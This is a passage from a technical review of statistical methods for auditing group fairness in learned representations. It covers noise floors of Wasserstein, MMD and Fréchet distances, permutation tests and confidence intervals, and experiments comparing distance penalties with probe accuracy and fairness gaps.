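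| Estimate | How the error shrinks | Extra data needed to halve it in 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact W1 | n^(−1/d) | about 1,000,000 times |
| Squared Gaussian distance | d²/n for the bias, √(d/n) for the random error | 2 times for the bias, 4 times for the random error |
| Sliced distance | about n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Sinkhorn divergence, fixed ε | n^(−1/2), with a constant that depends on ε and d | 4 times |
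| Gaussian-kernel MMD² | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |

### Small groups and changed rankings

Suppose a hospital compares several ethnic groups with its largest group, and the embeddings are independent of ethnicity. According to the earlier table, a group of 1,000 will be about 17 away from another group of 1,000, and a group of 60 will be about 34 away. The whole difference comes from the number of patients, but a reader would conclude that the encoder serves the smallest group worst.

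The floor can also reverse a comparison between encoders. Suppose encoder A has 128 coordinates and shifts the groups apart by 1, while encoder B has 768 coordinates and shifts them apart by only 0.5. Under each encoder, both groups have identity covariance. B is better because its worst parity gap is 0.197, compared with 0.383 for A. But with 1,000 people per group, the estimated squared Gaussian distance averages 9.5 for A and 297 for B. B's average is lower only with more than about 384,000 people per group.

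The ranking of two encoders can also change with sample size when they have the same number of coordinates. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the bias of FID is close to K/N, where N is the number of generated images and K depends on the generator. They trained two generators with identical architectures and found that which one scored better depended on the sample size, so using the same N for both does not make the comparison fair. Chen and colleagues cite an example with 2,048 coordinates in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two Gaussian distributions in the wrong order.

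### Estimating the floor

An audit, like a probe, should start with people whose data were not used to train the encoder. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, several earlier methods kept the parity gap within a limit on the validation data but often exceeded it on the test data for the same task. The validation data had been used to choose settings, so they were no longer unseen.

The auditor can then draw equal numbers from each group and average over many draws. If the smallest group has 60 people, every comparison uses 60 from each side. This removes the penalty for small groups, but it discards data and raises the floor for everyone. In the 768-dimensional example, the mean term becomes 25.6 for every pair. The floors are equal only if the groups have similar spread, because each group contributes its total variance divided by its sample size.

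Random splits measure the floor, the distance that sampling alone produces when the representation is independent of S. The auditor pools everyone regardless of S, randomly splits them into two groups of the same sizes as the real ones, and computes the distance between the groups. Repeating this many times gives the floor and its variation. For a distance within a label, the auditor has to shuffle only people with that label. All images of one patient should go into the same group.

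In *APEX*, Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) randomly split each of six image datasets in half 20 times and compared the halves. FID averaged between 17 and 62, even though both halves came from the same dataset. This floor was predictable, varying by only about 1% from split to split. An MMD estimate with a polynomial kernel stayed near zero and was sometimes negative. The sliced distance had a small positive floor that varied by 2% to 7%.

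They then blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged the images, and counted a change as detected if its average distance exceeded the 95th percentile of the random-split distances. The sliced distance and Gaussian-kernel MMD each detected 96.7% of the changes on embeddings from CLIP, an image and text model, and 93.3% on embeddings from another model, DINOv2. The sliced distance's positive floor therefore did not make it worse at detection. FID detected 87.2%, but it used embeddings from an older network, which may explain the lower rate. With only 20 splits, the 95th percentile depends on the one or two largest values, so an audit should use hundreds of splits.

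The auditor can correct an estimate by subtracting the average random-split value. This works better for squared distances, because sampling noise and a true shift add up on that scale. In the 768-dimensional example with 1,000 people per group and a shift of 0.5, the squared mean term averages 1.79, of which 1.54 comes from sampling noise and 0.25 from the shift. The correction leaves 0.25 on average, but a single corrected value can be negative.

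### Extrapolating to an infinite sample

If the bias is close to K/n, plotting the squared distance against 1/n gives a nearly straight line, and the line's value at 1/n = 0 estimates the squared distance for an infinite sample. Chong and Forsyth computed FID on 15 subsets of different sizes from a pool of 50,000 generated images, the smallest with 5,000 images, and fitted a line. To test this, they used 50,000 images to predict the score for 100,000, and the predictions were accurate.

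Chen and colleagues describe a version with two points. Split n people into one set of n/3 and another of 2n/3, compute the squared distance D on each, and take

2 × D(2n/3) − D(n/3).

The first part has a bias of 2 × 3K/(2n) = 3K/n. The second part has the same bias, so the two cancel for any K. In an audit of two groups, both sample sizes have to be reduced by the same proportion. In the 768-dimensional example with identical groups, the average is about 297 with 1,000 people per group and 148 with 2,000, and the formula returns about 0.

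The method fails when the subsets have fewer people than coordinates, because the floor then no longer shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 30 and 60 people per group, the average distances are roughly 1,330 and 1,200, and the formula estimates a distance of more than 1,000 when the true distance is 0. For a group of 60, the auditor would need to reduce the number of coordinates first or use only the mean term.

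Chen and colleagues show that extrapolation leaves an error of order √(d/n) + d³/n², compared with √(d/n) + d²/n for the uncorrected estimate. They propose a method that also removes higher-order terms and reaches √(d/n), the best possible rate. In their tests on image generators, a related method was as accurate with 10,000 images as Chong and Forsyth's method was with 50,000. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) also uses extrapolation to score simulated particle showers.

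### Permutation tests

A permutation test checks whether the observed distance is larger than chance would produce, using the same shuffles as the random splits. If 12 of 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The bias does not invalidate the test, because the shuffled distances have the same bias. An auditor who uses a neural critic has to retrain it for every shuffle.

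The test can detect smaller shifts when the floor varies less. In the 768-dimensional example with 1,000 people per group, the mean term has a floor of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so a test at the 5% level detects a shift of 0.5 about nine times in ten. The covariance term has a standard deviation close to 1, so the same test on the full Gaussian distance would usually miss that shift. An auditor can test the two terms separately, with a stricter threshold for each.

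Other tests measure how far the data are from satisfying a fairness criterion. *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) takes a trained classifier and finds the smallest change to people's features, measured by W2, that would make the classifier fair. A change larger than chance would explain is evidence of unfairness. The test covers versions of equal opportunity (equal true-positive rates) and equalised odds that compare average scores.

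Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, extend this to models that predict a number. For a linear model with weight vector w and a requirement of equal average predictions, the squared distance has a simple form:

T = (difference in average predictions)² / (‖w‖² (1/p0 + 1/p1)),

where p0 and p1 are the groups' shares of the sample. If the groups are equal in size and the difference is 0.5 with ‖w‖ = 1, T is 0.0625, because the cheapest repair moves everyone by 0.25 towards the other group. When the averages are truly equal, T times the sample size follows a scaled chi-square distribution, so the test needs no shuffling. It took 2.7 seconds per simulated experiment, against 35.9 for a permutation test. It also raised fewer false alarms, but the permutation test detected slightly more real differences in samples below about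 130.

Their test compares only averages. Two groups whose predictions follow N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) would pass, although the parity gap between them could reach 0.32. In their data on student grades, one model's average predictions for girls and boys in Portuguese differed by 0.07 points on a 20-point scale, a significant difference (p = 0.01). Another model's average predictions in mathematics differed by 0.10 points, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.65). A p-value depends on the spread of the predictions and the number of students as well as the size of the gap.

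### A non-significant test is not evidence of independence

Permutation tests and projection tests assume that the groups are equal, or that the model is fair, and reject that assumption only on strong evidence, so they rarely reject it when there is little data. If one group in the 768-dimensional example has 60 people instead of 1,000, a test on the mean term detects the shift of 0.5 only about one time in ten. In the other cases, the difference would not be significant, although a downstream model could still produce a parity gap of 0.197.

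*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) measures bias by the sample size needed to detect a difference in error rates. One face-recognition model correctly identified 93.44% of Black women and 93.78% of Black men, and detecting that gap reliably would take a sample of about 88,600. For a different model and pair of groups, detecting a gap of nearly 7 points would take a sample of only 214. An audit of 1,000 people would very likely find the second gap and miss the first.

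In a very large sample, such as a million patients, a difference too small to affect any decision can be highly statistically significant. The auditor therefore needs a range of plausible values for the distance.

### Confidence intervals for a transport cost

When Z or a model's score is a single number, a central limit theorem gives a confidence interval for the distance. Del Barrio and colleagues prove that, for p > 1, the sample value of W_p^p (W2² when p = 2) is approximately normal for large samples, and show how to estimate its variance from the data. When p = 2 and the two groups are normal and differ only by a shift μ, the variance constant is 4μ². In the running example μ = 0.5, so the constant is 1, and with 1,000 people per group the standard error of W2² is √(2/1000) = 0.045. A sample value of 0.25 then gives a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.34 for W2², or 0.40 to 0.58 for W2.

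The variance estimate needs a large sample to be accurate. In simulations where the true variance was 4, samples of 50, 100 and 200 gave estimates of 5.98, 3.06 and 5.13. The estimates settled near 4 only at a sample size of about 5,000.

The same result supports the test described earlier, in which the auditor starts by assuming that the distance is at least Δ0. For W2, the auditor concludes that the distance is smaller than Δ0 if the sample value of W2² is below Δ0² − 1.645 × (standard error). With Δ0 = 0.6 and a sample value of 0.25, the cut-off is 0.29 for 1,000 people per group, so the distance passes. For 100 people per group, the cut-off is 0.13 and the same value fails. Because a small sample makes this test harder to pass, it is better suited to certifying fairness than a test that starts by assuming equality.

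In several dimensions, an earlier theorem for W2² gives a normal limit centered on the expected value of the sample estimate, not on the true distance. These differ by the bias, so a confidence interval for the true distance built on this theorem would be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap misleads near zero

The normal limit also requires the groups to differ. As μ falls to 0, so does the variance constant 4μ², and a skewed distribution replaces the normal one. MMD behaves the same way. Deka and Sutherland (2023) explain in *MMD-B-Fair* that the estimate of MMD² is approximately normal when the groups differ, but when they are equal, the estimate multiplied by the sample size follows a weighted sum of chi-square variables.

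The ordinary bootstrap draws new samples with replacement from each group's sample, recomputes the distance many times and reports the middle 95% of the results. But the two original samples already differ by chance, and resampling keeps that difference and adds a second round of noise. For identical groups with 768 coordinates and 1,000 people each, the mean term is about 1.5 in the original samples and about 3.1 in the bootstrap samples. The interval runs from roughly 2.8 to 3.3, so it excludes both the true value of 0 and the observed value of about 1.5.

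Subtracting the extra 1.5 centers the interval correctly but leaves it too wide, because the bootstrap values have a standard deviation of 0.14 while the true sampling standard deviation is 0.08. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling people between groups, so any remaining difference between the groups is due to chance.

### Using a test to train the encoder

Deka and Sutherland's method, MMD-B-Fair, trains an encoder so that an MMD test has little power to tell the sensitive groups apart, while another test can still separate people with different labels. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. They found it harder to lower the power than to raise it. When they computed a permutation threshold from the same people as the MMD estimate, the threshold and the estimate moved together, and training rarely pushed the power below about 0.5.

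They solved this by training against a hypothetical block test. It splits the sample into b blocks of B people, computes the unbiased MMD² in each and averages the results. The average is approximately normal even when the groups are equal, so the power has a simple formula:

Φ(√b × MMD²/√V − t),

where V is the variance of the estimate in one block and t is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. They use several kernel widths at once so that the encoder cannot hide information at a scale that one kernel would miss. A second version applies the test within each label, which targets equalised odds.

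On a dataset of insurance claims with age as the sensitive attribute, new classifiers trained on the finished representations predicted five conditions that were not used in learning those representations. The within-label version had parity gaps of 3.6 to 17.9 percentage points. The adversarial method of Madras and colleagues had a gap of 47.7 points on every task, and its accuracy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. A method based on mutual information reduced the gaps to at most 2.3 points but was less accurate on all five tasks.

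Deka and Sutherland also found that ordinary classifiers could not predict the attribute from the representations better than by always guessing the larger group, but an MMD test with a trained kernel was much more sensitive. Low power at one sample size also does not imply independence. In the running example, a test on 8 people per group would detect the shift only about a quarter of the time.

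### Guarantees with a stated confidence

FRG, a method by Luo and colleagues, tests an encoder with an adversary on held-out people. The user chooses a limit ε on the worst parity gap and a probability δ of exceeding it. FRG pairs the held-out people from the two groups and computes an upper confidence bound on the gap. If the bound is above ε, FRG returns "No Solution Found". It doesn't try a second encoder on the same people, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

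Each method was trained 20 times on each of three datasets with δ = 0.1. FRG kept the gap below ε in at least 90% of the runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Most of the six earlier methods exceeded ε more often than FRG. FARE did not, and it also comes with guarantees, but its certified limits were often several times larger than the user's desired ε.

The amount of data this check needs does not depend on the number of coordinates, whereas the floor of a distance does. Suppose the adversary outputs yes for half of each group and δ = 0.1. With m pairs of people, the confidence bound is about 1.16/√m above the measured gap, so setting aside more people tightens the bound but does not correct for a weak adversary. Certifying ε = 0.04 takes about 850 pairs if the measured gap is 0 and about 3,400 if it is 0.02. If the smaller group has only 60 people and each person appears in one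 pair, no encoder can pass with ε below 0.15.

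## Whether smaller distances went with fairer predictions in experiments

A small distance can limit how unequally a downstream model treats the groups, but most models stay well below that limit, and auditors can only estimate the distance. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether smaller measured distances go with fairer predictions. Some researchers measure the distance on an encoder trained for another purpose. Others add the distance to the training loss, so that the encoder learns to reduce it, and then examine the predictions.

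### Distances measured on encoders trained for another purpose

Alloula and colleagues asked why extra training data from a group sometimes improves a model's accuracy for that group and sometimes doesn't. They suspected that a group needs its own training data only if the encoder places it apart from other people. They tested this by comparing groups within each label with the three measures described earlier: total variation and W1, each averaged over coordinates, and the Fréchet distance.

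A network was trained on a random part of the data, and its last layer was then retrained separately on each of 11 datasets of equal size. Across these datasets, one group's share of the data rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The slope of the group's loss against its share measures how much the group depends on its own data. Three networks and three random draws of the data gave nine runs for each share.

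| Data | Task | Test examples | Attributes compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | Fluid around the lung | 26,590 | 10, including sex, age, race and X-ray view |
| HAM10000 skin images | Malignant or benign | 1,000 | 4, including sex and age |
| Civil Comments | Toxic or not | 12,243 | 5, including whether a comment mentions race |

Each dataset also had a random split for comparison.

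The first experiment tested a case where the answer was known: a network that sorts coloured digits into odd and even needs to recognise the digits but not their colour. Total variation was 0.17 between digits above and below 5. It was about half that between red and green digits, close to the value for a random split. When the retraining data contained fewer digits from one of the two ranges, accuracy on that range dropped sharply. Changing the share of red digits made almost no difference.

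On the real datasets, the further apart groups were on any of the three distance measures, the more their accuracy depended on their share of the training data. For chest X-rays, the largest distances were between types of image. When the whole network was retrained, going from no examples of a group to only that group raised its balanced accuracy by 3.4 points for X-ray view and 2.6 for portable or fixed scanners, compared with 0.9 for age and 0.4 for sex. Across datasets and measures, the correlation between distance and the slope of accuracy against training share ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 for networks retrained in full or trained from scratch, and from 0.60 to 0.95 for embeddings from two large radiology models.

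These correlations come from few data points. The skin data have five, counting the random split, and with five points a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The comments have six, and two other explanations fitted them about as well as distance did. The slope had a correlation of 0.93 with the original network's accuracy on a group and −0.95 with the group's class imbalance. Neither explanation held consistently across the three datasets, which is a better argument for distance than the correlations themselves.

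In the skin data, total variation was above 0.25 for every attribute, even the random split. Sampling noise alone can produce a value this large, because Alloula and colleagues sorted each coordinate into 50 bins, only 175 of the 1,000 test images were malignant, and the smallest group had only 60 images. For a normally distributed coordinate, splitting the images at random into halves gives an average estimate of about 0.36 among malignant images and 0.17 among benign ones, or 0.27 overall. The same calculation for the chest X-rays gives about 0.05.

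Alloula and colleagues also prove a bound for two models that use the same representation and differ only in the proportion of each group in their retraining data. If the total variation distance between the groups' representations is at most ε within each label, a group's balanced accuracy can differ between the models by at most 2ε plus the difference in overall accuracy. They report that the bound is mostly between 0 and 0.25 outside the skin data. However, they calculate it from the average total variation over coordinates, while the theorem requires the total variation of the whole vector. In the earlier example of 1,024 coordinates with a shift of 0.5 spread evenly over them, the average is 0.006 and the total variation of the whole vector is 0.197. The reported figures are therefore not guaranteed limits, and the evidence for the hypothesis comes from the correlations.

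One experiment tested whether distance between groups causes accuracy to depend on group shares. It trained an X-ray network with a penalty on the distance between group means, in units of the spread within groups. Total variation fell from 0.995 to 0.87 over five attributes. The change in a group's accuracy across shares fell from 0.010 to 0.000, but overall accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.737. This loss was nearly six times the change that the penalty removed, so the network may have become less sensitive to group shares because it had learned less about the disease. The groups were also still far apart after training, which makes the bound uninformative.

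These experiments measured how much a group's accuracy depends on the training data, which can be zero even when the parity gap is large. In the chest X-rays, 28% of patients over 60 had fluid around the lung, against 16% of younger patients, so a perfect model would have a parity gap of 0.12 between the age groups regardless of how the researchers divided the training data. Total variation within labels limits violations of equalised odds, but Alloula and colleagues did not compare it with gaps in error rates.

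### A penalty that fell together with the fairness gaps

*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* reports a measure of dependence and the fairness gaps for the same training runs. BERT, a language model whose weights stay fixed, turns each text into an embedding. A small network predicts the label from the embedding, and its last hidden layer, with 300 coordinates, is the task representation. A second network, trained beforehand to predict the sensitive attribute S, gives another vector for each text. The training loss adds β times the Wasserstein dependency measure between the two vectors, which is the W1 distance between the distribution of pairs from the same text and the distribution of pairs matched at random.

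The measure differs from a distance between groups in how it treats group size. Suppose that 40% of one group and 60% of the other get a yes. W1 between the groups' decisions is 0.2 whatever their sizes. For the dependency measure, the paper codes each category as a vector with a single 1, and proves that with straight-line distance the measure between decision and group equals

(√2/2) × Σ_s P(S = s) Σ_y |P(Ŷ = y | S = s) − P(Ŷ = y)|.

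This gives 0.14 for two groups of equal size but only 0.027 if the first group is 5% of the population, even though the parity gap is 0.2 in both cases. Matching people at random changes few pairs when 95% of them belong to one group. An auditor who wants to protect small groups should not use this measure on its own.

The measure also uses the second network's prediction of S in place of the true attribute. The paper proves that this can hide a dependence of up to 2√2 times that network's error rate. The network predicted S with 99% accuracy on one dataset and 88.5% on the other. At 88.5% accuracy, the hidden dependence can reach 0.33, which corresponds to a parity gap of 0.46 for two equal groups and a yes/no decision. The theorem therefore guarantees little for the second dataset, even if the measured distance is zero.

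The Bias in Bios dataset has 257,000 short biographies for training and 99,000 for testing. The task is to predict one of 28 occupations, and the sensitive attribute is gender. The Moji dataset has 100,000 tweets for training and 8,000 for testing. The task is to predict whether a tweet is positive or negative, and the sensitive attribute is whether it is in African American or Standard American English. The main fairness score is the root mean square gap in true-positive rates over the classes. With β = 1, this gap fell from 0.388 to 0.086 on Moji and from 0.149 to 0.110 on Bias in Bios, and accuracy did not fall on either.

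The researchers then varied β and plotted the measure on the training texts against the gaps on the test texts after each pass through the data. They trained with a critic but computed the plotted values by exact matching. As β rose, the measure and the gaps in both demographic parity and true-positive rates fell together. Beyond β = 5, the gaps levelled off. The results on the biographies were:

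| β | Accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates | Probe accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.8% | 0.128 | 98.1% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 0.110 | 96.7% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 0.111 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 0.114 | 86.1% |
| 100 | 81.2% | 0.121 | 77.7% |

Nearly all of the reduction in the classifier's gap had come by β = 1. Larger penalties kept removing information about gender but didn't shrink the gap further.

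In one variation, the researchers replaced the second network's hidden vector with its predicted group. The penalty then compared task representations across two categories, which made it closer to a distance between groups. The gap rose from 0.086 to 0.350 on the tweets and from 0.110 to 0.125 on the biographies. The version least like a distance between groups gave the fairest classifiers, so it is hard to count the experiment as evidence for group distances.

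### Penalties judged by probes

Other studies of distance penalties report how well a probe can recover S afterwards, without any gap in decisions. In 2022, Colombo and colleagues compared five penalties on tweets from two collections. In the collection called DIAL, the sensitive attribute was race, inferred from the tweet's location and wording, and the tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentions another user. The classes and groups were balanced, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers trained one encoder from scratch, a recurrent neural network, and fine-tuned another, BERT. They tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 10 in steps of a factor of 10. For the mention task, their table of selected results includes:

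| Penalty | Recurrent network: task | Recurrent network: probe | BERT: task | BERT: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 66.1% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| Adversary | 77.0% | 55.4% | 82.2% | 75.3% |
| W2 between Gaussians, diagonal covariances | 77.6% | 50.0% | 79.0% | 53.0% |
| Gaussian-kernel MMD | 77.8% | 58.0% | 80.0% | 52.4% |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 77.8% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 52.3% |

With the recurrent network, the Jeffreys and Fisher–Rao penalties reduced the probe's accuracy to about 53%, with task accuracies of 73.4% and 75.6%. With BERT, they reduced task accuracy to 60% or less. Colombo and colleagues recommend the Gaussian W2 penalty for encoders trained from scratch and the Sinkhorn divergence for BERT. The case for Sinkhorn on BERT is weaker than the recommendation suggests, because the two penalties differ there by less than a point in the table. The W2 penalty got that result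 at a weight of 0.01, a tenth of Sinkhorn's. At larger weights it reduced task accuracy far more, so it may need more careful tuning.

They also tested whether a lower penalty value goes with a less successful probe. For each penalty, they collected 50 checkpoints from runs with different weights and tasks, trained a new probe on each and correlated its accuracy with the penalty's value. The absolute correlation was at least 0.78 except for Jeffreys on the mention task and Fisher–Rao on the mention task with BERT. The adversary's loss and an estimate of mutual information correlated poorly with the new probe's accuracy. These results are good evidence that a distance's value tracks how easily a probe recovers S while a given encoder trains against that distance. The results don't justify using the distance to compare separately built encoders, whose vectors have different scales.

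Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, compared probes of different strengths. Instead of matching the groups to each other, they push each group's vectors towards the same standard normal distribution. One version penalises, for each coordinate with mean μ and variance σ² in a group,

½(σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²),

which is zero only when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. It ignores correlations between coordinates, so it resembles a Gaussian distance with diagonal covariances. The other version uses the characteristic function, the average of e^(i t·z) over a group, which determines the whole distribution. It samples random vectors t and penalises the squared difference from the characteristic function of the standard normal. If t itself follows a normal distribution, this is a squared Gaussian-kernel MMD between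 the group and the standard normal.

They tested both versions on the Adult data, where the task is to predict high income and the sensitive attribute is sex. The table gives the balanced accuracy of probes trained to predict sex, so guessing would score 50%. For the two matching methods, the weaker probe is a logistic regression and the stronger one is a deep network. For the earlier adversarial methods, the weaker probe comes from the family of classifiers used in training, and the stronger one comes from a more expressive family.

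| Method | Income accuracy | Weaker probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier adversarial methods | 84.8–86.1% | 66.7–72.1% | 74.5–85.2% |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.4% | not applicable | 59.6% |
| Matching characteristic functions | 85.0% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| Matching means and variances | 85.0% | 51.7% | 57.5% |

For the adversarial methods, the stronger probe's balanced accuracy was 8 to 16 points higher than the weaker one's, so their representations can still reveal sex to classifiers outside the family used in training. Fair Normalizing Flows, which trains a separate invertible network for each group and requires a person's group as input when in use, leaked much less information about sex. Matching means and variances reduced the logistic probe's accuracy almost to chance, as the theory predicts, but the deep probe gained nearly 6 points by using other differences.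 Matching characteristic functions left a smaller gap between the two probes.

The best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the groups' representations. The stronger probes' scores therefore imply that some decision rule has a parity gap of at least 0.13 on the characteristic-function representation and 0.15 on the moment-matched one. The lower bound is between 0.49 and 0.70 for the adversarial methods. Sinigaglia and colleagues tried larger probes, which scored lower. A larger network can represent everything a smaller one can, so its lower score must come from how it trained, not from a lack of information.

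A second set-up on the same data uses plain accuracy, where always guessing the larger group gives 67.5%. The proposed methods scored 67.8% and 67.9%, so they appear to leak almost nothing about the sensitive attribute, while three earlier methods scored 77.6% to 88.8%. The balanced scores are more informative because the groups differ in size.

The encoders also produce very small representations, with one to three coordinates, and the penalties worked best with the fewest. The researchers accept such small representations because they train a new encoder for each task. A hospital that wants one set of embeddings for many tasks could not do this. The researchers also acknowledge that the characteristic-function distance may be less effective in high dimensions.

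Neither study reports a parity gap for its task classifier.

### When probes and fairness gaps disagree

Some experiments report probe accuracy and decision gaps for the same representations. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* compares its penalty with many earlier methods, including these two:

| Method | Tweets: gap | Tweets: probe | Biographies: gap | Biographies: probe |
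|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.388 | 87.9% | 0.149 | 98.0% |
| Wasserstein dependency penalty | 0.086 | 86.9% | 0.110 | 96.5% |
| Gate, with balanced training and a fine-tuned BERT | 0.099 | 100% | 0.096 | 100% |
| Con, demographic-parity version | 0.119 | 54.2% | 0.157 | 76.3% |

The gap is again in true-positive rates. Of the four methods tested on the biographies, the one with the lowest probe accuracy had the largest gap, and the one with perfect probe accuracy for gender had the smallest. On the tweets, the dependency penalty cut the gap by more than three quarters but barely changed the probe's accuracy. In another test on the tweets, the researchers applied the penalty to the networks' outputs instead of their hidden layers. Probe accuracy dropped from 86.9% to 64.5%, but the gap rose from 0.086 to 0.298.

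Part of the disagreement arises because a probe for S concerns all people together, whereas the true-positive gap concerns only people with the same label. A classifier can also ignore the coordinates that reveal S, or use them to correct for differences between the groups. The paper cites Lohaus and colleagues, who found that networks trained to satisfy demographic parity often encode the sensitive attribute more clearly.

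The opposite also happens. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, edits embeddings so that both groups have approximately the same distribution. The method alternates between rotating the space and reshaping each coordinate to a standard normal, separately for each group. Since a new person's group may be unknown, a classifier first predicts it and then the matching transformation applies. Saillenfest reports that probes on the edited embeddings fell to the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. New classifiers trained on the edited embeddings gave these results:

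| Data | Embeddings | Task accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 80.0% | 0.164 | 0.572 |
| Biographies | Edited | 70.2% | 0.091 | 0.391 |
| Tweets | Original | 75.8% | 0.156 | 0.269 |
| Tweets | Edited | 71.0% | 0.094 | 0.086 |

If the edited embeddings were independent of gender, every classifier's parity gap would be zero apart from sampling error, which is far too small to explain a gap of 0.391 on 98,000 test biographies. Even if 0.391 is the sum of the gaps over all 28 occupations, guessing gender from the predicted occupation alone would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.6. The probe therefore missed information about gender that an occupation classifier used without being trained to find it. This information likely comes from people whom the first classifier assigned to the wrong group, because their embeddings go through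 the other group's transformation.

Saillenfest also reduced the gaps without changing the embeddings. For each of 50,000 training texts, a map produced a copy that resembled the other gender or dialect, and the classifier trained on both the originals and the copies. The three maps were a shift by the difference in means, an affine map that matches means and covariances, and the reshaping method, here with known groups.

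| Training data | Biographies: true-positive gap | Biographies: parity gap | Tweets: true-positive gap | Tweets: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.171 | 0.568 | 0.155 | 0.268 |
| With mean-shifted copies | 0.136 | 0.534 | 0.154 | 0.265 |
| With copies matched on means and covariances | 0.099 | 0.449 | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| With reshaped copies | 0.099 | 0.464 | 0.114 | 0.168 |

Every row used the original test embeddings, so the distance between the groups never changed. The fairness gaps still fell, which shows that the same distance can go with quite different levels of fairness. On the biographies, adjusting only means and covariances, as in the Gaussian approximation, reduced the gaps as much as reshaping the whole distribution. On the tweets, it reduced them much less, and shifting the means had almost no effect.

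### Distances as training targets and as outside measurements

The studies used distances in different roles and judged them by different outcomes:

| Study | What it compared | Role in the experiment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alloula and colleagues | Total variation, W1 and Fréchet distance within labels | Measured on finished encoders, plus one training penalty | Dependence of a group's accuracy on its share of the data |
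| *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* | Wasserstein dependency measure | Training penalty, with its value recorded | Parity and true-positive gaps, probe accuracy |
| Colombo and colleagues | Gaussian W2, MMD, Sinkhorn, Jeffreys, Fisher–Rao | Training penalty, with its value recorded | Probe accuracy |
| Sinigaglia and colleagues | Moments and characteristic functions | Training penalty | Probe accuracy |
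| Saillenfest | Whole distributions | Aim of the edit | Parity and true-positive gaps, probe accuracy |

During training, the encoder can lower a distance in ways unrelated to fairness. It can shrink the scale of Z or move the difference into features that the penalty ignores, such as correlations between coordinates. It can also lose information about the task, and a classifier that has learned nothing treats everyone alike. In the text experiments on the tweets with β = 0.1, the rule for choosing the best training epoch picked one with a gap of only 0.005, but the classifier's accuracy was 50.4%, no better than chance. An epoch chosen for accuracy had a gap of 0.315. A drop in the gap is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the distance unless accuracy holds up, as it did at β = 1. Even then, the smaller distance may not explain the smaller gap, because training changed the whole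 network.

The distances in Alloula and colleagues' main experiments avoid this problem because an encoder trained for another purpose has had no chance to adapt to the measure. But the experiments compared attributes rather than encoders. Patients photographed from the front and from the side differ in many more ways than men and women do, and any of these differences could affect both the distance and the accuracy. The comparison therefore supports ranking attributes within one encoder, for example to decide which groups need more training data, but not choosing between encoders by their distances.

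None of the five studies tests whether encoders with smaller distances lead to smaller parity gaps on new tasks when the encoders weren't trained to reduce the distance. Pouget and colleagues retested representations on unseen tasks, but they did so to compare training methods. Del Barrio and colleagues recorded W2 and disparate impact at every step of a repair, but only for the scores of one classifier.

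To test directly whether smaller distances go with fairer predictions, researchers could put the embeddings of a dozen or more encoders on a common scale and estimate each distance on the same held-out people, subtracting the noise floor. They would then train many downstream models on each encoder's embeddings and correlate the distances with the average and largest fairness gaps. A distance might well predict the average gap, which reflects ordinary use of the embeddings, but not the largest, which reflects a vendor trying to discriminate, or the reverse.
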